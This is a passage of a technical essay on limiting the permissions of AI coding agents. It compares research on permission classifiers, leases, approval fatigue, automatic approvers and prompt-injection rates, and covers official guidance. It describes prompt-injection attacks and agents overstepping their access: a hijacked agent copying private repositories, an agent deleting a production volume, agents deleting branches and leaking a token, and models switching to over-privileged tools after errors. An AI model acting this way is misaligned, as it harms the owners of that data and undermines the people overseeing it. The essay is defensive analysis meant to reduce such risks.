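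The larger difficulty is predicting what access a repair will need. Nobody knows why a build failed until somebody has read the log, and the log may lead to a second problem that needs different access. It's easier to establish afterwards what a task needed. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a tool that checks the permissions requested by a repository's rules for coding agents. It runs the same task with and without a permission, and reports the permission as suspicious if the task's tests pass both times. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a broader method that adds limits on network, files and administrator rights to an existing coding benchmark and measures how the agent's success and costs change. Both methods suit repeated work better than build repairs, where ten fixes that didn't need a new library version are weak evidence that the next one won't.

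If the shop's guess is too narrow, the agent stops and a developer has to step in, or the agent looks for another way, as the agents that published screenshots did. If the guess is too broad, nothing happens until a mistake or an attack makes use of the surplus. One rough rule is to grant a permission at the start if

*q* × *C* > *m* × *D*

where *q* is the chance that the task needs it, *C* the cost of stopping to ask for it, *m* the chance of misuse and *D* the damage that misuse would do. Nobody can measure *m* well, but the rule shows why equal confidence shouldn't lead to equal treatment. An agent that will probably need to read a log can have that permission at once, whereas one that is just as likely to need to delete pods can wait.

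### Levels at which access can be cut

| Level | Possible limit on the invoicing agent | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | It has no restart tool while it repairs a build | Any use of the tools that are left |
| Calls | A program outside the model allows three uploads per build | Harmful code in a permitted upload |
| Arguments | The log tool accepts only the staging group and the last hour | Reading everything in that hour's log |
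| Data returned | The log tool returns the lines around an error, with customer names removed | Following an instruction in those lines |
| Delegation | A sub-agent that reads logs can't upload code | Passing a misleading summary to the main agent |

Hiding tools is the simplest of these limits, but it can only allow or remove a whole tool. An agent needs an upload tool to upload even one branch, and that tool may let it write to any branch. Limits on the tool's arguments can restrict it to particular branches. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) applies such limits to details such as the account number and amount of a bank transfer. Its system, PAuth, opens a permission dialog whenever the user's request doesn't determine a value, so a vague request leads to more dialogs.

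A sub-agent is a helper that an agent starts for part of its task. Surapani and colleagues point out that sub-agents may have separate memories and credentials, and that authority can drift as one agent delegates to another. In a well-designed chain it only shrinks:

allowed(sub-agent) ⊆ allowed(main agent)

This prevents a sub-agent from gaining power, but it doesn't make its reports trustworthy. If the log reader follows an injected instruction, its report can still lead the main agent to upload something.

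### Choosing the permissions

A team can set permissions once for each agent, determine them from the task's text, add them when the agent requests them, or grant them for a limited time.

| Approach | When the decision is made | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | At set-up | Covers every task the agent might get |
| Computed from the text | When the task arrives | The text may not reveal what the task needs |
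| Added on request | During the task | Somebody has to judge each request |
| Leased | During the task, with an end time | Misuse may take only seconds |

A fixed set of permissions works well for an agent with one repetitive job. The invoicing agent has three jobs: repairing builds, reading logs and restarting pods. The shop could define a set for each and have the developer choose one when she starts the agent. That takes one click and no prediction by a model. This approach becomes awkward when there are dozens of kinds of task, or when one task turns into another halfway through.

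### Computing permissions from the task's text

Noyan's September 2026 evaluation tested whether software could choose which permissions an agent should get for a task. It used 600 synthetic requests from a fictional company with six departments. Each request was labelled with which of fifteen permissions it needed. An agent received a permission only if three checks allowed it: a fixed limit for the department, a classifier that read the request, and a set of rules against dangerous combinations, such as reading a database and sending requests to the web.

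The main classifier was RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter language model small enough for a company to run itself. Noyan trained it on 500 of the requests and compared it on the other 100 with a simple method based on word frequencies and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that received six examples.

| Classifier | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks refused a needed one | Precision |
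|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the fifteen kinds. The small model was more cautious than Haiku but refused more permissions that tasks needed. For the evaluation of the whole system, Noyan set a higher confidence threshold for granting riskier permissions: 0.8 for the most dangerous group, 0.6 for the middle one and 0.4 for the rest.

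The classifier alone removed 84.2 per cent of the weighted permissions, nearly all of the full system's 84.4 per cent reduction. The department limits added the other 0.2 points by removing two permissions that tasks needed. The rules against combinations removed nothing further, because no forbidden combination got past the classifier.

Granting all fifteen permissions counts as 31 weighted points per task. The full system granted about 4.9 points, of which only about 0.5 were unnecessary, but it withheld a necessary permission in 23 per cent of tasks. Before the experiments, Noyan had set a standard for use in a company, which required a system to refuse a needed permission in fewer than 10 per cent of tasks and to have a precision of at least 0.90. No version met both conditions. The closest version used a fixed list for external email instead of the classifier, and still refused a needed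 permission in 18 per cent of tasks.

*Ajar* (2026) uses different tests and also shows why results should include both kinds of error. It measures how many unnecessary calls a defence allows, weighted by harm, and how many necessary calls it allows. Two defences scored almost the same on unnecessary calls, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed differed by 37 percentage points.

Noyan also tested what happens if an attacker gets past the classifier, so that only the other two checks remain. The rules against combinations then reduced the permissions of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 per cent, but blocked 6 to 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. In the data department, 28 of 90 tasks lost web access because the department was also allowed to read uploaded files, although none of those tasks needed both. Noyan suggests checking combinations while the agent works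 and blocking the second permission only when the agent tries to use it, but hasn't tested this.

An attacker who altered a request could also mislead the classifier, and testing with harmless requests can't reveal this. The shop could reduce that risk by giving the classifier only the developer's words, without the log. But the classifier would then have to decide from "fix the failing build" alone whether the agent needs a new library or a restarted pod.

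### Adding permissions on request

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that starts with narrow permissions and revises them as the agent learns more:

1. A language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments.
2. A program checks each call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.
3. After a tool returns its result, the model may propose new rules.
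4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't.
5. Progent applies a narrower set of rules automatically. A wider one needs approval.

For the invoicing agent, the first rules might allow it to read only the log of one failed build. If a library appears to have caused the failure, the model that writes the rules proposes access to the package registry, and the request waits for approval. An injected instruction can mislead this model but not the solver, so the agent's permissions never grow without approval.

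On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office tasks with prompt injections, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. A simpler defence, which only hid tools from the agent before it started a task, let through more attacks on AgentDojo and interfered more with ordinary work. This supports also limiting the arguments an agent can pass to its tools.

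In the main tests, however, Progent approved every request for wider permissions, to imitate a careless user. These low rates therefore come mostly from the language model writing good rules, and they don't measure the guarantee. Refusing every expansion made the agent safer still but limited what it could do, and careful human review brought successful attacks on AgentDojo down to zero. Only 6 per cent of rule changes needed approval, but a team can't work out from this how often the agent would interrupt somebody, because the figure is a share of changes, not of tasks.

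The benchmarks cover banking, travel, email and similar work. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to OpenHands, a coding agent, but gave it the same office tasks. Rules that restrict a tool's arguments are probably weaker for coding tasks. A rule can restrict a bank transfer to one recipient, but a rule that allows the command for running tests also allows any code the tests contain. The easiest way to install Progent also does not cover tools built into the agent, and in a coding agent these often include the tool that runs commands.

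### Leases and a budget

Progent requires a decision each time an agent requests more access, and its permissions don't expire at a set time. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes to handle both problems with temporary leases. The agent has a small baseline of permissions that it always holds. Its owner sets an envelope, which is the most access the agent can get without a policy change. Within the envelope, the agent can lease permissions until a set expiry date, and each lease draws on a budget that refills over time. A ceiling overrides all of this by listing the combinations of permissions that the agent may never hold.

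While the agent holds leased permissions, it pays per minute

*ρ* = *s* × Σ (*h* × *w*)

where the sum runs over the leases. Here *w* is the power of the operation, 1 for reading and 3 for writing, and *h* starts at 1 and rises with each recent request. The multiplier *s* is the factor 1/(1 − *φ*) from the discussion of exposure, which grows as the session nears a forbidden combination. More powerful permissions also expire sooner: a lease lasts at most 60/*w* minutes, so an hour for reading and 20 minutes for writing. If the budget runs out, the system withdraws every lease.

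The paper works this through for a developer with 50 repositories, two public and 48 private. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. The agent's baseline lets it read public issues, which strangers can write, so every session starts with one of the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two and *s* is 1.5. The developer asks the agent to fix a failing build in one of the public repositories:

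1. The agent leases read access for 1.5 units a minute. After six minutes it has found the fault and spent 9 units.
2. It then leases write access. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so *s* rises to 3, and the second request costs slightly more than the first would have. The total is about 14 units a minute.
3. Six minutes later it has uploaded the repair, for another 84 units, and gives up both leases.

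The repair uses 93 units. If the agent had asked for read and write access together at the start and kept both for 20 minutes, it would have used 12 units a minute, or 240 in all, and held write access more than three times as long. Most of the reduction comes from releasing the leases early. An agent that asked for both at the start but released them after 12 minutes would have used 144 units.

The same simulation includes the attack described under exposure, in which a hijacked agent reaches eight private repositories. The budget prevents access to a ninth but doesn't limit what the agent can copy from the eight, because it holds each one for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy everything. Only the ceiling stops the data from leaving, by blocking the public pull request.

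The ceiling must also apply after a lease ends, because the agent still has the private code in its context. The session therefore keeps the properties until the system discards that context. The hijacked agent asked for a pull request again fifteen minutes after losing its access, and the system still refused. Sub-agents inherit the properties, and the agent can't clear them by starting a new session, because only the owner can start one.

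The build repair, like the attack, is only an illustrative simulation, so it isn't evidence that an agent would use its budget so sensibly. The ceiling also depends on how a team labels each permission. In the example, only writes to public repositories count as a way for data to get out, so the invoicing agent could do its job because the shop's repository is private. If the shop counts every upload as a change, as the Rule of Two does, the ceiling blocks every repair. The system also controls only what it has issued, so it could neither have blocked the old token that an agent found in a file at PocketOS nor counted its use against the budget.

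When an agent keeps leasing the same permission, the system proposes that the owner add it to the baseline. The paper rightly treats this proposal as the start of a review, because frequent use shows that the agent needs the permission, but it may still be unsafe for the agent to hold it permanently.

The shop can use time-limited leases without adopting the prices. GitHub's installation tokens last an hour, but the upload tool outside the virtual machine could stop accepting branches after 20 minutes, or as soon as the agent opens its pull request.

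### Teaching agents to prefer less access

An agent with several permitted ways to do a task can still choose the most powerful. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), the study mentioned under exposure, tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could complete it, three of which had more power than it required. In one task, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The first call to each weaker tool returned a temporary error, but a second call would have worked. The study counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before trying all three weaker ones.

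Six models did this in more than 30 per cent of tasks, including Qwen3-8B, a small open model, at 64.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10 per cent. The problem grew worse after failures. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool in 5 tasks as its first choice, in 13 after trying one weaker tool, and in 35 after trying two.

The headline result depends heavily on those scripted errors. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 tasks on eight models. Without the scripted errors, two of the small models used a powerful tool in only 8.1 and 6.1 per cent of tasks. But the original measure is too lenient in one respect, because it doesn't count cases where an agent tries each weaker tool once and then uses a powerful one. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18.0 per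 cent of tasks by that measure, but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3 per cent.

Ordinary safety training doesn't seem to stop models from making over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues found that training one model to refuse harmful requests cut its harm score from 41.9 to 6.7 per cent, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. Training aimed at these choices worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0 per cent with little loss of general ability. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) continued this work with another small model and, according to Parkinson and colleagues, found that a written instruction helped more after training than before.

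The elastic proposal assumes that agents will respond if they can see what each permission costs. Parkinson and colleagues tested a simple form of this by adding a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description. They also tried an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and retry after an error. Qwen3.5-397B improved most:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Completed the task without one |
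|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly changed the order in which the model tried its tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 19.9 per cent of tasks without extra help because it usually reported the errors and stopped. This counts as a failure in the study, though a developer whose agent runs unattended might prefer it to a direct write to the database.

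The case for teaching agents to use less access is that external controls can't choose between two permitted ways to do a task, and that an agent that manages with less will request extra access less often. But even with labels and an instruction, the most improved model used a powerful tool in two out of five tasks. None of these tests included an attacker. A hijacked agent is no longer trying to do the user's task with as little access as possible, and an attacker who can alter a tool's description can also alter its label.

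Enforcement would also have solved the problem in the tests. Any of the weaker tools was sufficient, so removing the three powerful ones would have prevented every over-privileged choice and left every task possible. The shop can do the same wherever it knows what access is sufficient, and should let the agent choose only where it could tolerate a wrong choice.

To an agent, a refusal looks much like the errors that led these models to use more powerful tools. The PocketOS agent, for example, deleted a volume after a credential mismatch. When the shop's tools refuse a request, the reply should therefore state that the limit is deliberate, that retrying won't help, and which colleague can grant an exception.

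## When an exposure is acceptable

Narrow permissions, a sandbox and short leases all reduce what an agent could do, but any agent that can do useful work can also do some harm. The exposure that remains after all these limits is the residual exposure. Somebody has to decide whether it is acceptable, and the colleague who grants an exception needs some basis for that decision.

### Necessary, tolerable and accepted

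People who approve access often treat three separate judgements as one. An exposure is necessary if the agent can't do its task without it. It is tolerable if the possible harm meets a standard the organisation has chosen. It is accepted if someone entitled to take the risk has decided to do so, which security teams call risk acceptance.

An exposure can be necessary for a job and still be unacceptable. Suppose the shop also wants the invoicing agent to repair production, and the only credential available is a token that can delete the production database and its backups. The agent needs the token for that job, but the shop should change the system or give up the job rather than grant the token.

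An exposure can also be tolerable even if no one has properly accepted it. Suppose the developer who set up the agent let it read the payment team's staging logs without asking the team. The logs contain nothing sensitive, and the team might well have agreed.

Approval does not make an exposure acceptable either. A director might approve a token "for managing web domains" without knowing that it can also delete stored data. PocketOS had roughly the same misunderstanding about its own token.

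The shop needs a standard for judging which exposures are acceptable. Four are in common use, and they lead to different answers in two cases. The first is write access to the invoicing repository, where the main branch is protected, every merge requires review and the test job holds no secrets. The second is the production token that can delete backups.

### Expected loss against benefit

The most familiar standard compares averages. The shop accepts an exposure if

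*B* > Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> × *L*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *B* is the yearly benefit, *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the yearly chance of accident *i* and *L*<sub>*i*</sub> is the loss it would cause. This assumes that the shop can estimate the chances and can measure benefits and losses in the same unit. It also assumes that a rare disaster is no worse than a series of small losses with the same average, and that the people who benefit may impose the loss on whoever suffers it.

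These assumptions matter little for the repository. If the agent saves £20,000 of developers' time a year and a serious accident there costs £10,000, the agent is worth having even with one such accident every year, so the shop doesn't need a precise estimate of how likely an accident is.

The decision about the token depends on that estimate. Suppose losing the database and its backups would cost £4 million, and repairs to production would save £8,000 a year. The shop breaks even if the yearly chance of that loss is 8,000 / 4,000,000, or 0.2 per cent, which is one accident in 500 years. It can't tell whether the real chance is 0.02 or 2 per cent. Averages are also misleading here, because a shop that goes bankrupt in the third year never collects the later savings. Much of the loss would also fall on customers, who get little of the benefit.

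### A cap on the worst case

Under a second standard, only the blast radius matters. Anthropic cites Claude Mythos Preview as a model whose blast radius it judged too high to ship in April 2026. The strict form of this standard rejects any exposure whose worst case exceeds a fixed limit, however unlikely that case is. The reasoning is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well, that some losses outweigh any benefit, and that a team can identify the worst case and enforce a limit on it.

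The token fails immediately, because one mistaken request could delete both the database and the backups.

The repository is harder to judge. A harmful line in a pull request could reach production after the merge and send out customer records. But blast radius covers the damage that *one* failure could do, and a harmful merge takes two, the agent's and the reviewer's. If the shop counted it as the agent's worst case anyway, it would have to refuse the agent and, by the same reasoning, every developer who can open a pull request. If the reviewer approves everything, however, the agent's failure is enough to cause the damage, and the shop should treat production as part of the agent's exposure.

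### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law has a standard for hazards that nobody can remove entirely, such as those of heavy machinery. Whoever creates the risk has to keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. The shop could leave out a measure *m* only if

*c*(*m*) > *k* × Δ(*m*)

where *c* is the measure's cost, Δ is the expected loss it would prevent and *k* is well above 1. Regulators combine this with an upper limit, above which they will hardly ever allow the risk at all.

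To apply this standard, the shop needs to know its alternatives more than the size of the risk. If the tests ran in the same job as the publishing key, write access to the repository would not meet the standard, because separating the tests from the key takes a few hours. Once they are separate, the shop could reasonably run test scripts without reviewing them first, because that review mainly protects the source code.

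The token fails as long as the shop can cheaply move its backups to another account. If the provider offered only tokens with full access and there were nowhere else to keep backups, the token would pass, because no further reduction in exposure would be practicable. The upper limit exists for such cases.

In its deployment guide, Anthropic similarly advises teams to match their safeguards to their threats and operational needs. A developer on a laptop needs less protection than a company that processes many customers' data. This advice helps a team choose between a container and a virtual machine, but not judge when its safeguards are sufficient.

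### Parity with a human contractor

A team can also ask whether it would give a contractor the same access, a comparison Anthropic made after its phishing exercise. This justifies giving an agent access only if the team would be right to trust the contractor, the agent is no more likely to fail than the contractor, its failures would do no more damage, and both are under the same restraints.

All four conditions are doubtful. Companies often give people too much access. A contractor can be sued, and will usually ask before doing something odd. She also works at human speed, whereas the PocketOS agent's request destroyed a database in nine seconds. Other contractors don't share her mistakes, but a malicious prompt that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, at every company that uses it.

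Parity with contractors is therefore a better reason to refuse an agent access than to grant it. If the shop wouldn't give a contractor the production token, it shouldn't give it to an agent. The shop should probably also reconsider any practice of giving contractors that token.

| Standard | Write access to the invoicing repository | Production token that can delete backups |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Acceptable on any plausible estimate | Depends on a probability that nobody knows |
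| Cap on the worst case | Acceptable if the review is a real check | Unacceptable |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Acceptable once the cheap measures are in place | Unacceptable while a cheap alternative exists |
| Parity with a contractor | Acceptable | Depends on how careful the company is with people |

The shop should apply the cap first to losses that nobody can undo, because this doesn't require estimating a probability. For other losses, the shop can add every measure that costs little compared with the loss it prevents, then use expected loss to decide whether the remaining access is worth having.

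### Which safeguards count

To apply a cap, the shop has to decide which safeguards it can rely on. A safeguard reduces the worst case only if it works whatever the model decides, covers the route in question and is outside the agent's control, and someone should also have tested it. A token that can't delete backups qualifies, as does a backup in a separate account that the shop has successfully restored. Such limits can have faults, as Anthropic's proxy did, but they treat the same request the same way every time, so a team can find the faults by testing.

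Training, automatic classifiers and human attention all lower the chance of an accident, so they reduce *p* but not *L*. Evidence on how much they reduce *p* has improved a good deal in 2026, though most of it comes from Anthropic, which sells the product it tested.

#### Approval prompts

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of approval prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Whether they notice a dangerous request is a better test of that.

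Anthropic had a research vendor run that test on 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic approver, a model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

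The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer who could lose a database. But that doesn't easily explain why they caught fewer commands as the sessions went on. That decline is what one would expect from approval fatigue, where people see so many prompts that they stop reading them.

The study also shows that combining the two checks would have added little. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic approver missed, or about 5 per cent. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the automatic approver alone. The shop therefore can't assume that a second check will catch its usual share of what the first one misses.

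People seem to pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of its plans, compared with 3 per cent of its permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. A sandbox also reduces the number of decisions, because commands that stay inside its limits don't need approval. Anthropic found that its sandbox cut prompts by 84 per cent. The shop should save human approval for merges and for rare actions that are hard to reverse.

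#### Automatic approvers

Auto mode, Anthropic's automatic approver, became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Anthropic had reported in May that auto mode missed about 17 per cent of overeager actions, which are harmful steps an agent takes while trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows that this figure comes from 52 real cases, of which auto mode missed about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent.

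In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the branch's history.

The newer tests produced lower figures. One of them used synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm.

| What the automatic approver had to catch | Cases | Share missed |
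|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands in the study with testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before improvements | Not given | 12% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | Not given | 7% |

Only the last two rows measure progress, because the others use different kinds of cases. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users had chosen their own mode and a model graded the sessions.

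Anthropic concedes that whether auto mode's 17 per cent miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably worse for someone who reads every prompt carefully. In August the company judged auto mode by whether it matched an average user clicking through prompts, which is a very low standard. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

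A team can't treat an exposure as harmless just because no attacker is likely to find it, since an overeager agent can misuse the access on its own. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In 2026, agents at several laboratories also reached outside systems without authorisation.

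#### Repeated injection attempts

Prompt injection adds an opponent who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with the same chance *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Anthropic reported that single attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 63 per cent chance in 1,000. Independence is only an approximation, since the measured figure after 100 adaptive attempts was 5 to 6 per cent.

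The published figures don't show how the risk grows beyond 100 attempts. If the true single-attempt rate is 0.06 per cent, which rounds to 0.1, the risk is 5.8 per cent after 100 attempts and 45 per cent after 1,000. If instead attempts succeed 1.5 per cent of the time against one target in fifteen and never against the rest, the risk is 0.1 per cent on one attempt and 5.2 per cent after 100, but never more than 6.7 per cent. Both assumptions fit the published figures fairly well, but their estimates for 1,000 attempts differ by a factor of almost seven. The shop would also have to guess how many attempts its agent will face.

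Newer models did better in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three newer Claude models in auto mode, and an average of 0.09 per cent succeeded with permission checks turned off. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, succeeded 5.83 per cent of the time with its own automatic reviewer and 19.03 per cent without it, though OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

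The attacks had been tuned against the older Opus 4.7, so the test doesn't show how the newer models would fare against an attacker who adapts to them. Even with zero successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, if all the attempts were independent. If the ten runs of each scenario mostly repeat one another, there are really only 72 cases, and the limit rises to about 4 per cent. Neither figure could show that the token's yearly risk is below 0.2 per cent.

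### The cost of refusing access

A standard for acceptable exposure should count what is lost by refusing access as well as the harm that access could do, because counting only harm would always favour refusal. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have rejected outright giving Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It now routinely grants that access and says its developers are more productive as a result. It argues that as agents take over work that once needed a person or a team, more is lost by not using them.

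The size of that loss is uncertain. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. But the keenest users may have adopted it first, and the number of pull requests is a poor measure of their value.

Refusal can also make people less safe if they work around it. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to turn the checks off. If the shop makes its rules so strict that developers run the agent on their own laptops, it loses the virtual machine, the proxy and the logs.

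These are good arguments for giving agents useful access, but they don't justify the production token. The benefit *B* is the gain over the next narrower set of permissions. An agent whose token can restart and update production, but can't delete backups, would repair production just as well. The power to delete backups therefore adds almost nothing to *B*, and we can reject it under the expected-loss test without estimating *p*. Write access to the repository does add to *B*, because the agent has to upload a branch to deliver a repair.

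### What official guidance asks

Governments haven't settled on a standard for acceptable exposure, but they have set out what an organisation should do before accepting a risk. The most detailed advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), which six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote together. CISA (2026), a US co-author, announced it on 1 May.

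The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until standards mature, they want organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent or could be dropped.

This advice clearly rules out the production token. Whether it allows the invoicing agent to read source code depends on whether the shop considers its code sensitive. The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they set no threshold, so each organisation has to decide what "low-risk" means.

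They are more specific about responsibility. An organisation's policies should state who owns the risk and who is legally accountable. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The owner should use only components whose risks she fully understands and accepts, including the risks of any outside processes they may trigger. She could not accept the risk of letting the invoicing agent upload, for example, without knowing that an upload starts the build pipeline.

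The guidance also gives an example of an acceptance going out of date. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access and reviews its permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on it, and an attacker later takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's access to approve payments. The audit log looks normal because the agent was allowed to do all of this. The shop should therefore treat an acceptance as expired whenever the agent's tools, permissions or surroundings change.

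The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners list network egress among the actions that may need human approval. If the shop required approval for every download, approval fatigue would soon set in. Instead, a person should approve each destination once, and the proxy should enforce the list of approved destinations.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. Its draft paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demonstration project and asks for comments. It asks how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how to link each action to the person who authorised it, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. The draft sets no rules and leaves each organisation to assess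 threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) divides responsibility for an agent among several parties. Developers should build stop mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with. Deployers, such as the shop, should decide how much autonomy to grant and when to reduce it. Outside evaluators should test whether the agent meets the deployer's criteria, and whoever controls the agent's environment should be able to reverse its effects.

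Bengio and colleagues want agents to earn more autonomy by demonstrating reliability. They treat approval fatigue as a weakness in human oversight, and cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers causing it deliberately. They call their findings on agents exploratory, and leave out agents that work as designed but pursue the wrong goals. They also stress that no single party controls every safeguard, so a vendor's assurances can't replace the shop's own decision.

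None of these documents specifies how senior the person accepting a risk must be. A sensible rule is that whoever accepts a risk should control the resource and answer for its loss. The developer who wants the build fixed by Friday shouldn't make that decision. The head of the invoicing team can accept the exposure of its repository, since her team would have to repair most of the damage. The payment team should decide about its own logs. Losing the production database would affect the whole company, so only the directors could accept that risk, and even they can't waive what the shop owes its customers by law or contract.

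## Exposure tables as the case for a deployment

Each person who accepts some of the invoicing agent's risks knows their own system, but nobody has yet looked at everything the agent can do. An exposure table lists all of it in one place. Each row covers one resource and shows what the agent can reach, why it has that access, what limits it, and whether the remaining exposure is acceptable. Several projects publish something similar for their own tools, and two of them come to opposite conclusions about the same exposure.

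### What projects publish

claude-sandbox is an open-source tool that runs Claude Code in a restricted environment inside a development container. Its developers decided what it would promise before they designed any defences. According to claude-sandbox's *2. A credential-isolation tool, not a general-purpose sandbox* (2026), it protects credentials from an attacker who reaches the model through a prompt, a file or a tool's reply. The developers rejected the broader aim of containing any program, because that would promise more than they could deliver.

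claude-sandbox's *Deliberately exposed and out of scope* has two tables. One lists what Claude can reach on purpose. Its main rows, in plainer words, are:

| Path | Mode | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The project folder | Read and write | Editing it is the point of the tool |
| The sandbox's own settings file | Read | The launcher needs it, and a hijacked session mustn't be able to loosen the next one |
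| Claude Code's settings, skills and hooks | Read and write | They survive when the developer rebuilds the container |
| GitHub and GitLab login tokens | Read and write | Claude needs them to upload code |
| Program data and caches | Read and write | Plugins work without new rules |
| Network | Not applicable | Claude needs its model provider and the code-hosting sites |

The other table lists what the tool doesn't protect against. Apart from a row on unsupported set-ups, it contains:

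| Exposure | Why | Mitigation expected from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the project folder | Claude has to read them | Keep secrets somewhere else |
| The host's kernel | The tool isolates credentials, not hostile programs | Keep the kernel up to date |
| Data sent to internet sites | Claude needs the internet | Add an egress filter or Claude Code's own list of domains |
| Credentials in unusual places | The installer can't find every mounted folder | Check the mounts |

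These tables are unusually candid, but the "why" column gives the reason for an exposure and leaves out the damage it could do. For example, every development container that mounts Claude Code's settings folder shares it, so a hijacked session in one container could leave a hook there for an agent working on a different project.

OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft for an open-source agent that people use through messaging apps, has a table with a row for each threat instead of each resource. The table rates likelihood and impact, then gives an overall risk level and a priority. The risk levels don't follow consistently from the ratings, since two threats with medium likelihood and critical impact have different levels, one critical and the other high. The table ranks only 13 of the 22 threats in the catalogue. OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* adds current mitigations and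 residual risk for individual threats, but the table has no column for who accepted a risk or when to review it.

GitHub publishes a list of risks and mitigations for its Copilot agent, but the list doesn't cover residual exposure. The only mitigation it gives for leaks of sensitive information is the firewall, so a customer has to work out what could still leak through the sites that the firewall allows.

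### Readable credentials

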